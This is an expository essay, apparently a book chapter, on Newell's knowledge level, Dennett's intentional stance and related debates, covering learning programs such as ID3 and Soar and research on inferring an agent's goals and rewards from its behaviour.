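Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a rule he called the unity condition. Observers may credit an animal with beliefs and desires only if doing so unites cases that would otherwise seem unrelated. A sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical fails the test, because an observer can explain this behavior by mentioning only the chemical. An animal that gets food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, may pass, because the cases have nothing in common except that they are ways of getting food. Bennett thought this rule would let Dennett stop crediting thermostats with beliefs and drop the word "stance", which makes it sound as if observers may choose whatever description they like.

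Bennett also distinguished whether a person really has a belief from whether the belief is an item inside her, two questions that Dennett's critics tended to merge. It may be a solid fact that the commuter believes there is a strike, even if no item inside her is a belief. This fits Newell's view that agents have knowledge although no structure in them is the knowledge.

Dennett accepted that some questions about what people believe have no exact answer. One example concerns Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in France, where he hears about a city called "Londres" and comes to believe that it is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and decides that London is not pretty, without realising that it is the same city. Kripke asked whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Dennett replied that we know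 exactly what state Pierre is in, and that the difficulty arises only when we try to describe it as a list of beliefs. He called such talk a "hugely idealized oversimplification", and compared the case to two kinds of gull that biologists cannot firmly class as one species or two.

### Knowledge as a state inside the agent

Kirsh's thesis defends a stronger realism than Dennett's. Kirsh was answering critics who thought knowledge exists only relative to an observer. In their view, a scientist who ascribes knowledge to a system uses something like a translation manual for its behaviour. Another scientist might use a different manual, and if the two disagreed, no fact could settle who was right, even in principle.

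Kirsh replied that knowledge states are real, intrinsic states of a system, and "potentially as robust as any in science". Philosophers of science usually call something robust if several independent methods detect it. For example, an observer might infer from a commuter's route that she knows about a strike, ask her about it, and see whether she warns a colleague. If all three methods indicate that she knows, it is hard to argue that her knowledge exists only in the observer's description of her.

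Agreement of this kind does not show that the knowledge is intrinsic, because a pattern in her behaviour would produce the same agreement. To show that it is intrinsic, researchers would also have to connect her knowledge to what goes on inside her. Kirsh did not expect them to find a stored sentence for each thing she knows, a view he attributed to Chomsky. He thought that what a system knows limits what mechanisms it can have, and that explaining how was the deepest problem facing cognitive scientists.

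A sceptic could use the knowledge level without believing that an agent's goals and knowledge are real features of it. Kirsh mentioned the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that scientists can accept a theory without believing it is true, as long as they believe it fits what people can observe. But van Fraassen meant this to apply to every science, including theories about electrons, so it is no more an objection to the reality of knowledge than to the reality of electrons.

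Bennett held that an animal's beliefs consist partly in facts about how it behaves, and would behave, in various surroundings, so these facts are not merely evidence for the beliefs. Observers can therefore be right or wrong about what an animal believes, but they cannot find out by examining the animal alone. Bennett thus rejected both the idea that observers can ascribe whatever beliefs they like and the idea that beliefs are intrinsic to the animal. His view fits Newell's definition of knowledge in terms of the environment better than Kirsh's view does.

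### A machine that answers from a table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine about which these views disagree. It can hold a typed conversation as well as a person can, but only by looking up its replies in a giant table. The table contains a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to that point. Block's intuition was that such a machine would have no mind.

Nobody could build this machine, because if each message could be any one of a million sentences, a conversation of ten messages would require a table with about 10⁶⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But the case is still a useful test. If someone tells the machine about the bus strike and asks how to reach the office by nine, and the machine recommends a taxi, does it know about the strike?

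By Newell's definition, a system that looks up its answer in a table seems to have knowledge. An observer can predict the answer by assuming that the system knows about the strike and has the goal of giving good advice. The table and the process that searches it together count as a representation of this knowledge.

Newell said that a table of everything an agent knows would have to be infinite, but Block's machine needs only a finite one because it converses for only an hour. Newell's remark implies that no table could match an agent in every situation, but not that the machine knows nothing about the situations its table covers. Newell also accepted that a knowledge-level description can be a good approximation for a very simple component of a program, because the designer has restricted its goals and surroundings. Block's machine is restricted in a similar way, though to a far larger range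 of situations.

The machine also passes the test in *Real Patterns*, since its conversation is as easy to summarise as a person's. In reply to Block, Dennett asked how the table could have come about. A navigator who looks up answers in printed tables is not mindless, because someone has done the trigonometry beforehand. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake at night preparing witty replies for every occasion, they would still have been witty and his own. Dennett concluded that an intelligent agent must be responsible for the table's answers, even if inspecting the machine did not reveal who it was. He admitted that such a table could logically exist without this history, but did not think it could happen in our world.

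This leaves open whether the knowledge belongs to the machine or only to whoever filled in the table. Newell's theory suggests that it belongs to the machine. He remarked that if programmers rearrange a program's processing and it can then do something new, they have probably imported knowledge from their own minds. On his account, the program then has that knowledge, wherever it came from.

The machine has a weaker claim to knowledge if knowledge must be a single state that affects many different actions. Suppose a technician finds the entry that answers "Are the buses running?" at one point in the conversation and changes it from "no" to "yes". If the next question is how to get to work, the machine will still recommend a taxi, because that reply is in a different entry. If the commuter came to believe that the buses were running, her travel plans and her advice to colleagues would both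 change. A realist like Kirsh therefore has a reason to say that she knows about the strike and the machine does not. Researchers can try a similar test on a neural network by altering its internal states and seeing which answers change.

Dennett cared less about internal differences of this kind. He thought they matter to psychology only if they affect behaviour, and the technician's change affects it only because someone has tampered with the machine. But he said that a brain filled with sawdust could not sustain beliefs, because something in it has to be able to change when the agent changes its mind.

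### How knowledge can be about the world

Anyone who says that the machine knows about the strike assumes that its symbols stand for buses, not just for other symbols. Newell admitted that the knowledge level assumes this without explaining it. In a separate paper on symbol systems, he defined designation, the relation between a symbol and what it stands for. A symbol designates a thing, relative to a process, if the process's behaviour depends on that thing whenever it receives the symbol as input. In a travel app, for example, the symbol for the 8:10 bus designates the stored record of that bus, because the app uses the record whenever it processes the symbol.

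This explains how the symbol leads to the record, but not how the record is about a bus in the street. In *Los orígenes del problema de la articulación de niveles en el cognitivismo*, de la Rubia Guijarro (2012) argues that Newell's account covers only what happens inside the machine. Newell said that a system needs expressions that record features of the external world, but de la Rubia Guijarro thinks this phrase hides the whole problem. He also objects that the account does not explain what makes a representation correct or incorrect. If the travel app has last year's timetable, its processes run just as they would with the right one. The timetable is wrong only because the buses now leave at different times.

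De la Rubia Guijarro also argues that no level of meaning can be reduced to computation. He makes this case mainly against Pylyshyn, who gave the example of a man who sees an accident and telephones for help. If the man had thought he was watching a film being made, he would have behaved differently, although the scene was physically the same. Pylyshyn concluded that psychologists must mention what the man believes, but he also held that symbols in memory encode beliefs. De la Rubia Guijarro finds this contradictory because, if the symbols encoded the man's beliefs, psychologists could describe the symbols and would not need a level of meaning.

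This argument would also rule out describing programs as programs, since circuits encode them, yet programmers need those descriptions. A higher-level description can be reducible to a lower-level one and still show similarities that are hard to see at the lower level, as with Dennett's herbivores.

The objection about error is stronger. Even a complete description of the travel app's code and data would not show whether its timetable is right. Newell's observer can tell because he can see the street as well as the app. But then what the app knows about the buses depends partly on facts outside the app. Newell's table of correspondences matched knowledge with "symbol structures plus their processes", which leaves out those facts.

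## Using the knowledge level to design programs and to describe learning

Designers can use a knowledge-level description without deciding whether an agent's knowledge is a real feature of the agent. They can work out what a program should know before anyone writes it. As Basden describes it, this lets a knowledge engineer decide what the system has to know, a programmer decide how to represent it, and other people provide the operating system, the circuits and the silicon. Researchers had cited Newell's published address 328 times by May 2001, more than any of his other papers, but Basden found that the main interest came over a decade after it appeared.

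### Telling and asking

A knowledge base is the part of a program that stores what the program knows about its subject. Levesque (1984), in *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation*, defined one by what people can tell it and ask it, and not by the structures it contains. There are two operations:

TELL: knowledge base + statement → new knowledge base

ASK: knowledge base + question → yes, no or unknown

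Two programs that give the same answers after receiving the same statements have the same knowledge, even if one stores sentences and the other stores tables.

Levesque began with statements and questions in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties. He then extended the language so that it could refer to what the knowledge base knows. Suppose a bus company tells a travel app that it has cancelled either the 8:10 or the 8:20, without saying which. If a passenger asks whether the company has cancelled a bus, the answer is yes. If she asks whether it has cancelled the 8:10, the answer is unknown. If she asks whether there is a particular bus that the app knows is cancelled, the answer is no. This last question is about the app's knowledge as well as the buses, so it needs the extended language.

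In *Krypton*, Brachman, Fikes and Levesque described a system that they also defined by its functions. It keeps definitions separate from facts, using structured descriptions called frames for definitions and logic for facts. For example, "An express is a bus that makes fewer than five stops" is a definition, and "the 8:10 is an express" is a fact.

These designs cover only part of what Newell described. A knowledge base can act only by answering, and its only goal, if it has one, is to answer correctly. This makes its knowledge easy to test, because anyone can ask it a question. But the specification may still be impossible for any program to meet in full, because no procedure can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from what the knowledge base has been told.

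The same is true of chess, where knowing everything that follows from the rules would mean playing perfectly. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, still thought the knowledge level was excellent for specifying what a program should do, as long as designers had a way to turn the specification into a program that runs in reasonable time.

### From a specification to a program

Dietterich suggested starting with a deliberately naive program in which one part generates possible answers and another tests whether they are correct. The designer then improves the program by moving pieces of the test into the generator, so that the generator stops producing answers that would fail.

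For example, a naive program could sort ten numbers by trying their 3,628,800 possible orders until it found one that ran from smallest to largest. If the program generates only orders that start with the smallest number, 362,880 remain. The designer can apply the same improvement to the second place, the third and so on, without changing the specification, until the program is an ordinary sorting method that needs only 45 comparisons.

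Dietterich applied the same idea to MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed infections. At the knowledge level, MYCIN has the goal of finding out what is wrong with a patient and knowledge of how diseases are related to symptoms and test results. A naive program could meet this description by inventing patients, each with a diagnosis, and asking the physician whether any of them matched the real patient. A far more efficient program would ask the physician to describe the patient and then consider only the diagnoses that fit. Both programs would use the same medical knowledge and reach the same diagnosis, but the naive one would take too long for a physician to use.

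A list of MYCIN's goals and knowledge therefore leaves out how the program should use what it knows. Its designers have to decide what it should ask first, when it should settle on a few likely diseases, and when it should stop asking. To describe these decisions, they have to divide the work into stages or the program into parts. Newell's agent has no such divisions, so, as Rosenbloom and colleagues pointed out, the knowledge level has no laws of composition.

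Dietterich ran into the same difficulty with chess experts. He found it "very unsatisfying" that, on Newell's assumption, a beginner knows as much as a grandmaster who has studied for years. To resolve this, he divided the grandmaster into two systems. One knows the rules and could, in principle, search through every possible game. The other, which grows with study, is a large store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions.

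Some additions of this kind only amend Newell's theory. A designer might say that MYCIN knows to ask about simple symptoms before asking for an expensive test. That is more knowledge, and Newell allowed an agent's goals to include knowledge of useful methods. Dietterich's division of the grandmaster is a bigger change. Each half is still an agent with knowledge, but the grandmaster's strength depends on how the halves work together and on the impracticality of an exhaustive search, which would take far too long. Newell left such facts to the symbol level. Dietterich kept Newell's vocabulary but gave up the idea that an agent at the knowledge level has no significant parts. This hardly matters to designers, who can use whatever description helps them, but it weakens the claim that the knowledge level is a distinct level.

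### Should AI research begin with knowledge?

In his 1991 essay, Kirsh asked whether AI should start from knowledge-level theories. Researchers who thought it should usually believed that thinking is a kind of inference. They divided an intelligent skill into a fairly simple, general-purpose inference engine and a potentially very complicated store of knowledge about a particular subject. Repairing a circuit and understanding a sentence could use the same engine, so the two skills differ in the knowledge they require. On this view, the main task for researchers is to find out what a competent agent knows.

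This can be hard because some of the knowledge involves concepts that have no everyday name. The CYC project set out to record the knowledge that everyone has and assumes everyone else has. Its builders needed terms for tables and salt, but also technical terms such as "temporal projectability".

Researchers who accepted this starting point disagreed about how much of the knowledge a finished machine should store as explicit statements. Nils Nilsson wanted to store a lot of it this way, because a machine can use a statement for purposes its designer never foresaw and people can change a statement more easily than a program. Stan Rosenschein and colleagues thought designers could build much of it into procedures instead. Either way, someone must first work out what the machine needs to know.

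Rodney Brooks rejected this first step. He proposed that engineers add new behaviours on top of older ones, in a process more like evolution. They might then build a capable robot without having a theory of its task.

Kirsh also warned against confusing the designer's concepts with the machine's. A designer may store the statement that a pen is on a desk, using one symbol for the pen and another for the desk. But someone who understands this statement can also think of the pen on a chair or a book on the desk. Many theorists would add that a person who has the concept of a pen can usually recognise one. A knowledge base might answer every question about pens correctly yet be unable to tell a pen from a pencil.

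Starting with knowledge makes most sense when people can say what a program needs to know, as they can for bus timetables. It is less helpful for tasks such as recognising a face, which people do easily but cannot explain. Programmers often rely on learning for such tasks. Kirsh noted that much of AI had assumed researchers could study knowledge first and add learning later. The builders of Soar rejected this assumption, and so did the connectionists, who worked with neural networks.

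### Programs that only get faster

Newell had not discussed learning in his address, so Dietterich set out to describe it at the knowledge level. Roughly, he said that a system learns at this level if an observer has to credit it with more knowledge than before.

Applying this definition takes some care because a slow program may know more than its behaviour shows. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a later version of his argument, Dietterich therefore imagined giving the system unlimited time and memory before each action. Its knowledge is then whatever an observer would ascribe to it based on how it would behave with those resources.

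By this standard, some learning programs never come to know anything new. One of them was LEX2, which solved problems in integral calculus. It began with the standard methods of integration and could solve any solvable problem by trying them in every order. Suppose there are ten methods, and all of them can be applied at every step. To find a solution with two steps, the program may have to examine as many as 10 + 100 = 110 expressions. The integral of 5x has a solution of this kind:

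∫ 5x dx = 5 ∫ x dx = 5x²/2 (plus a constant)

LEX2 works back through its successful solution and forms a rule: if the expression is a number times a function, move the number outside the integral. On later problems of this kind, it can take that step immediately. It would eventually have found the same answer without the rule, so its description at the knowledge level has not changed.

Dietterich called this symbol-level learning. The new rule does not even guarantee that the program will run faster. When integrating 0 × x², for example, a program that follows the rule moves the zero outside the integral and carries on, although the whole expression is zero.

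The gains from chunking can still be large. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of Learning in Soar*, tested Soar on configuring VAX computers. When Soar started with no advice about where to search, the rules it stored by chunking during a task reduced the effort that task took by a factor of 3.6. When it repeated the same task, its solutions were 20 to 200 times shorter. The learned rules helped little with different tasks.

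### Programs that are told something new

Dietterich's example of a program that does gain knowledge was MRS, a database that can draw logical conclusions. A user tells it that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. If the user then asks whether Homer is mortal, MRS cannot answer, and extra computing time would not help. Once the user adds that Homer is a man, MRS answers yes.

An observer can predict this answer from what the user typed and the assumption that MRS's goal is to give correct answers. Dietterich called this deductive knowledge-level learning, because MRS comes to know only what users have told it and what follows logically from that. Levesque's TELL operation produces the same kind of learning.

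### Programs that go beyond their data

Programs that learn general rules from examples are the most difficult for Newell's theory. Ross Quinlan's ID3 was one of these. Dietterich imagined using it to sort objects into pretty and ugly. Each object is red or black, small or large, and square or circular.

A user first shows ID3 a small red square and says that it is pretty. ID3 then classes every object as pretty. Next the user shows it a large black square and says that it is ugly. ID3 now adopts the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. It could just as well have chosen size instead of colour, because either feature separates the two examples:

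| Object | If colour decides | If size decides |
|---|---|---|
| Small red square (shown as pretty) | Pretty | Pretty |
| Large black square (shown as ugly) | Ugly | Ugly |
| Small black circle | Ugly | Pretty |
| Large red circle | Pretty | Ugly |

Suppose an observer knows which examples ID3 has seen and assumes its goal is to classify objects correctly. The observer still cannot predict how ID3 will classify the small black circle. There are eight possible objects, and the user has classified two of them. Each of the other six could be pretty or ugly, so 2⁶ = 64 classifications fit the examples. The principle of rationality gives no reason to prefer one over another.

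To predict ID3's answer, the observer has to look at how it works. As Dietterich put it, the symbol level "shows through" to the knowledge level. ID3 represents its rule as a decision tree, a series of questions about an object's features, and it prefers the smallest tree that fits the examples. Machine-learning researchers call such a preference a bias. After one example, the smallest tree has no questions and classifies everything as pretty. After two, it has one question, about either colour or size, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

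Once ID3 has adopted the colour rule, an observer can again describe it at the knowledge level, as knowing that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. The description fails only at predicting what ID3 will learn next. Dietterich called this kind of learning nondeductive knowledge-level learning.

### Could the bias be knowledge?

An observer might try to keep the knowledge-level description by assuming that ID3 started with more knowledge. Suppose ID3 already knew that either all objects are pretty or all are ugly. The first example would then imply that all objects are pretty, which is what ID3 concludes.

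But this makes the second example impossible, because that example is an ugly object. ID3 first classifies a large black circle as pretty and then, after the second example, as ugly. In ordinary logic, adding a premise to an argument never removes any of its conclusions. So no fixed starting knowledge, combined with the examples, could imply both answers in turn without a contradiction.

Dietterich had another objection, based on a similar program called AQ11, which worked out rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. To explain this as deduction, an observer would have to say that AQ11 already knew something about soybeans. The observer would have to credit it with different background knowledge for every new subject, which Dietterich thought was absurd. AQ11 actually used the same bias each time, a preference for very general rules with as few alternatives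 in them as possible, which concerns only the form of the rules.

He conjectured, without proof, that none of the usual biases could be restated as a single set of beliefs about the world, and he credited Benjamin Grosof with finding an exception. If only a finite number of rules are possible, an observer can attribute to the program the belief that one of them is correct. Each example then rules some of them out by ordinary logic. This works for a program that waits until only one rule remains. ID3 does not wait, so such a belief would not explain why it chose colour while size was still possible.

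Dietterich also described an imaginary program that gains knowledge, in Newell's sense, without observing anything. It generates random strings of bits, keeps those that happen to form logical statements, and believes each one that is consistent with its other beliefs. Its knowledge keeps growing, although most of its beliefs could be false.

### Soar's reply

Dietterich's classification challenged the Soar group, who had hypothesised that chunking was enough for all learning. Chunking stores the results of work that Soar can already do, so it seemed able only to make Soar faster. Steier and colleagues acknowledged that people had doubted whether Soar could ever acquire new facts by chunking. By 1987 the group had tried chunking on two simple memory tasks: recognising a new object and recalling it later.

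Recognition was fairly easy. When Soar sees the nonsense word "gaf", it can store a rule that marks the word as familiar whenever it appears again. Recall is harder, because a rule made by copying the word works only when the word is already there, much as happened when Soar had to learn pairs of nonsense words. Rosenbloom and colleagues described a way round this problem:

1. Soar starts with the ability to produce each of the 26 letters, and builds possible words from them.
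2. It uses the word it has seen only as advice about which letter to try next. Without advice, it might have to go through as many as 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings.
3. It stops when it has built a word that it recognises as familiar but cannot yet recall.
4. It stores a rule that produces this word. Chunking leaves out the advice, because advice affects only how quickly Soar finds the result. The rule therefore works when "gaf" is absent.

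With this method, Soar may build the wrong familiar word and have to try again. The method also limits Soar to memorising what it can reconstruct from parts it already has.

This was a good answer to the doubt about new facts, because Soar had gained knowledge that did not follow from what it already knew. Dietterich accepted this, but he pointed out that the new knowledge came from Soar's surroundings and that chunking only stored it. In his terms, Soar had learned in the same way as MRS. He thought Soar would need something more, perhaps a way to express biases, to generalise from examples.

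In *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) gave Soar a stock of possible ideas that it did not yet believe, and used examples to select which ones it should believe. In one test, Soar had to learn what makes an object "good". The correct answer was that good objects are mobile, whatever their shape or size.

The first good object was wheeled, square and large. Soar stored these features along with more general ones, such as "mobile" for "wheeled" and "polygon" for "square". The second good object was tracked, elliptical and large, so Soar rejected "wheeled", "square" and "polygon" but kept "mobile". The third object, which was not good, was stationary, rectangular and large. Soar concluded that a good object has to be mobile. It had not yet determined whether a good object also has to be large, because all three objects were large.

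Rosenbloom and Aasman presented this as a compelling example of nondeductive learning in Soar. It shows that chunking can play a part in generalising from examples, but it is also close to Grosof's exception. Soar considered only definitions that combine one kind of mobility, one kind of shape and one size, taken from lists the researchers supplied. An observer who credited Soar with the belief that one of these definitions was correct could deduce all three steps. If the lists had grouped wheeled and tracked objects under "machine-made" instead of "mobile", Soar would have learned something different from the same examples.

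### What this means for systems trained on examples

Programmers who train a system on examples usually want it to do well on cases the examples do not cover, so they are relying on nondeductive learning. Even if they know exactly what is in the training data, they cannot predict what the system will learn just by asking what a rational agent would conclude, because the result also depends on how the system learns.

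Dietterich considered replacing logical deduction with a broader standard, under which an ideal learner would believe whatever was most plausible given the data. He thought probability theory was the best tool available, but it needs a list of possibilities, and that list depends on how someone chose to describe the world. In the example of pretty and ugly objects, a learner might treat colour and size as equally likely to determine whether an object is pretty. It would then give the small black circle an even chance of being pretty. If the user also recorded each object's weight and width, and these always corresponded to its size, there would be four equally likely rules. The circle would be pretty under three of them, even though the objects had not changed.

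Another option is to look for learning methods that work well in particular surroundings. In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for such methods, which requires that a method arrive, with high probability, at a rule that is approximately correct. Researchers can prove that some methods do this, but only by assuming something about the world, such as a limit on how complicated the correct rule can be. Dietterich placed the connectionists' work in the same practical tradition. They were exploring how the design of a network could provide a useful bias.

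Better data can reduce the influence of the learning method. Dietterich saw promise in programs that choose their own examples. ID3, for instance, would benefit from asking about a small black square. If the user called it ugly, ID3 could rule out classification by size alone. But 32 of the 64 classifications would still fit the data, and the user would have to classify all eight objects to eliminate the method's influence. Nobody can classify every possible photograph or sentence, so what a system learns from examples of these depends on its learning method as well as its data.

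## Why behaviour alone does not fix an agent's goals

If training data do not determine what a system will learn, an observer can watch what the system does after training. Newell thought that observers can infer an agent's goals from its past behaviour. People do this every day and are often right, but only because they also assume something about how the agent's goals lead to its actions. For example, people who watch a beginner lose at chess do not conclude that she wanted to lose, because they assume that beginners play badly.

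### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separated the two things an observer has to infer. One is a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, the rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, along with its biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy π if

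p(R) = π

Suppose a commuter takes the bus although a taxi is waiting. At least three pairs explain her choice:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for bus | Reward for taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the bus and acts rationally | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| She prefers the taxi and acts perversely | Takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | 1 |
| She takes the bus from habit and has no preference | Takes the bus, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

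Milder cases than the perverse commuter's are common. For example, a man who wants to stop smoking but lights another cigarette is also acting against a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function.

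Researchers already knew of two milder problems with inferring rewards. One is that doubling every reward leaves an agent's choices unchanged, which is harmless because its order of preference stays the same. The other is that an observer may have seen too little. A commuter who takes a free bus might like buses or might like saving money, and the observer can find out which by waiting until the bus company charges a fare. More observation does not solve the problem of the unknown planner. A high fare will drive away both a rational commuter who dislikes spending money and a perverse one who likes spending it. The problem remained even when Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knew the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that had not yet come up.

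This matters for building a machine that learns what people want by watching them and then helps them get it. The machine's shortfall is the difference between the reward it obtains for someone and the most it could have obtained. If every reward function is possible, then whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half of the worst possible shortfall. For example, if the worst possible shortfall is 100 points, the machine cannot guarantee a shortfall below 50.

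### Preferring simpler explanations

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this would help. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. Their proof that simplicity is not enough runs roughly as follows:

1. Any pair that explains a policy also contains the policy, because a program can recover it by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a few extra instructions, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
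2. A short program can turn the policy into a habit, by pairing a planner that always produces the policy with rewards of zero.
3. Another short program can turn the policy into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will then produce the policy. Reversing both the rewards and the planner gives a perverse version.
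4. These three empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Suppose the shortest description of everything the commuter would do is a million bits long, and each conversion adds at most 100 bits. Then any explanation of her behaviour is at least 999,900 bits long, and the habit explanation is at most 1,000,100.

If someone takes the correct explanation, reverses the sign of every reward, and adds an instruction for the planner to reverse the signs back before it starts, the behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to think the commuter wants to be on time rather than late.

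The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the single character 0, but they would need to know the correct explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the habit runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring simplicity only of the rewards or only of the planner also fails, because the habit has the simplest possible rewards and the other two empty explanations have very simple planners.

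Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that an explanation people would accept is more complex than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would lead observers away from it. Such an explanation has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so an acceptable explanation has to include judgements that are not in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the proof does not depend on it, because the explanations are already too close in complexity for simplicity to identify the agent's goals.

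### Assumptions that narrow the choice

An observer who wants a single answer has to add assumptions about the planner or the rewards that nobody can derive from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones but make random errors. This rules out the perverse commuter, but it leads observers to misread people whose errors follow a pattern. If a man always underestimates how long his walk to work takes, an observer who expects only random errors may conclude that he likes being late. Researchers can build particular biases into the planner, but they must first know which to include.

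People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred from this agreement that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Newell's observer, who imagines having the agent's goals, relies on one such assumption, that the agent would plan as the observer does.

Newell's principle of rationality assumes a planner that selects actions the agent knows will lead to its goals. This rules out an agent that knowingly acts against its goals, but different combinations of goals and knowledge can still explain the same behaviour. The commuter may take the bus because she wants to be on time and knows that it is fast, or because she wants to be late and wrongly thinks that it is slow. To decide between these explanations, the observer needs separate evidence of what she knows, such as having seen her read the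 timetable.

It is also easier to tell what an agent's beliefs are about if it has many senses and abilities. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Dennett's argument that a thermostat could control the water in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment, so nothing in the thermostat itself determines whether its "beliefs" are about heat or water. A system with richer senses is harder to reinterpret, because it would detect the new surroundings and respond to them. But these senses and abilities do not narrow down the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to complicated policies as well as simple ones.

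Another possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagined Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet, and the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he will probably win because he seems confident. She acts the same way in both cases but bases her prediction on different evidence. If Alice were a program, a programmer could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. This works only if the programmer is right about what the symbols in the code stand for, and nobody has labelled the symbols in a brain or a neural network.

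### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

The reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does also comes up in a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions will act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people inferred that a highly capable AI system must be pursuing a goal, because it would avoid inconsistent choices.

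Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that a system can maximise a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviours are goal-directed.

The first premise is easy to prove. Let h be everything that has happened to a system so far, and a the action it takes next:

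U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches maximises this function. But an observer would have to know when the robot will twitch before writing the function down, so they couldn't use it to predict anything new. Newell had rejected complete lists of preferences for a similar reason.

According to the comment, Shah's argument is "technically sound" but misses an important connection between consistency and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. How far consistency pushes a system towards such behaviour depends on what its preferences are about. If developers train a system by scoring outcomes, such as games won, they have some reason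 to expect it to have preferences about outcomes rather than twitches. However, that reason comes from the training, not from the theorem about consistency.

Another reply is to count only goals that are simple or that predict something. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, accept that any measure needs some way to exclude utility functions tailored to a particular policy. They mention penalising complicated utility functions, or considering only those about the effects of actions rather than the actions themselves. The twitching robot's function fails on both counts, because it is as complicated as the robot's policy and concerns only twitches.

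### Ten moves towards a charger

To see how a goal can earn support by predicting behaviour, imagine a robot on a grid that can move up, down, left or right. Its charger is far away to the right, and an observer sees it move right ten times. On the hypothesis that it wants to reach the charger and usually makes the best move, each of these moves had a probability of 0.9. If it was choosing at random, each had a probability of 0.25. The probabilities of all ten moves are:

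charger: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

random: 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

ratio: (0.9 ÷ 0.25)¹⁰ = 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 366,000

The moves are therefore about 366,000 times more likely if the goal is the charger than if the choices are random. Even an observer who had thought random movement a thousand times more likely would now favour the charger by 366 to 1.

But a robot that follows the rule "always go right", with occasional errors, would also make each of these moves with probability 0.9. The ratio between the charger and this rule is therefore 1, and another thousand moves to the right would not change it. To tell the two apart, the observer has to change the environment, for example by moving the charger to the left. A robot that wants to reach the charger should now go left with probability 0.9. One that follows the rule will go left only by mistake, with a probability of about 0.033 if it makes each of the three possible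 errors equally often. A single move to the left would favour the charger by 27 to 1, and a single move to the right would favour the rule by the same amount. Researchers made a similar change in the video game CoinRun by moving a coin that had always been at the right-hand end.

If the robot goes left, it may still be following a more complicated rule, such as "move towards the charger's light". The observer could test this by putting up a wall so that the robot can reach the charger only by first moving away from the light. Changes like this can distinguish between hypotheses that predict different moves, but they can't distinguish a robot that wants the charger from one that wants to avoid it and always makes the worst move for that purpose.

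### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test, based on Dennett's distinction between the physical and intentional stances. They describe a device by a rule that goes directly from what it has observed and done to what it does next. They describe an agent by the goal that it pursues. The test starts by treating the two as equally likely, and then applies Bayes' rule:

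P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)

G is the average probability of the observed behaviour across all the possible goals, and D is its average probability across all the possible device rules. Each average gives more weight to the goals or rules that the observer thought more likely beforehand.

They tried the test on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have the goal of reaching any one of the balloons, and could make mistakes. A device chose its move from its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these, and so about 10¹⁴ possible rules even without errors. The scores below are the negative logarithms of D and G, so a lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7:

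| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

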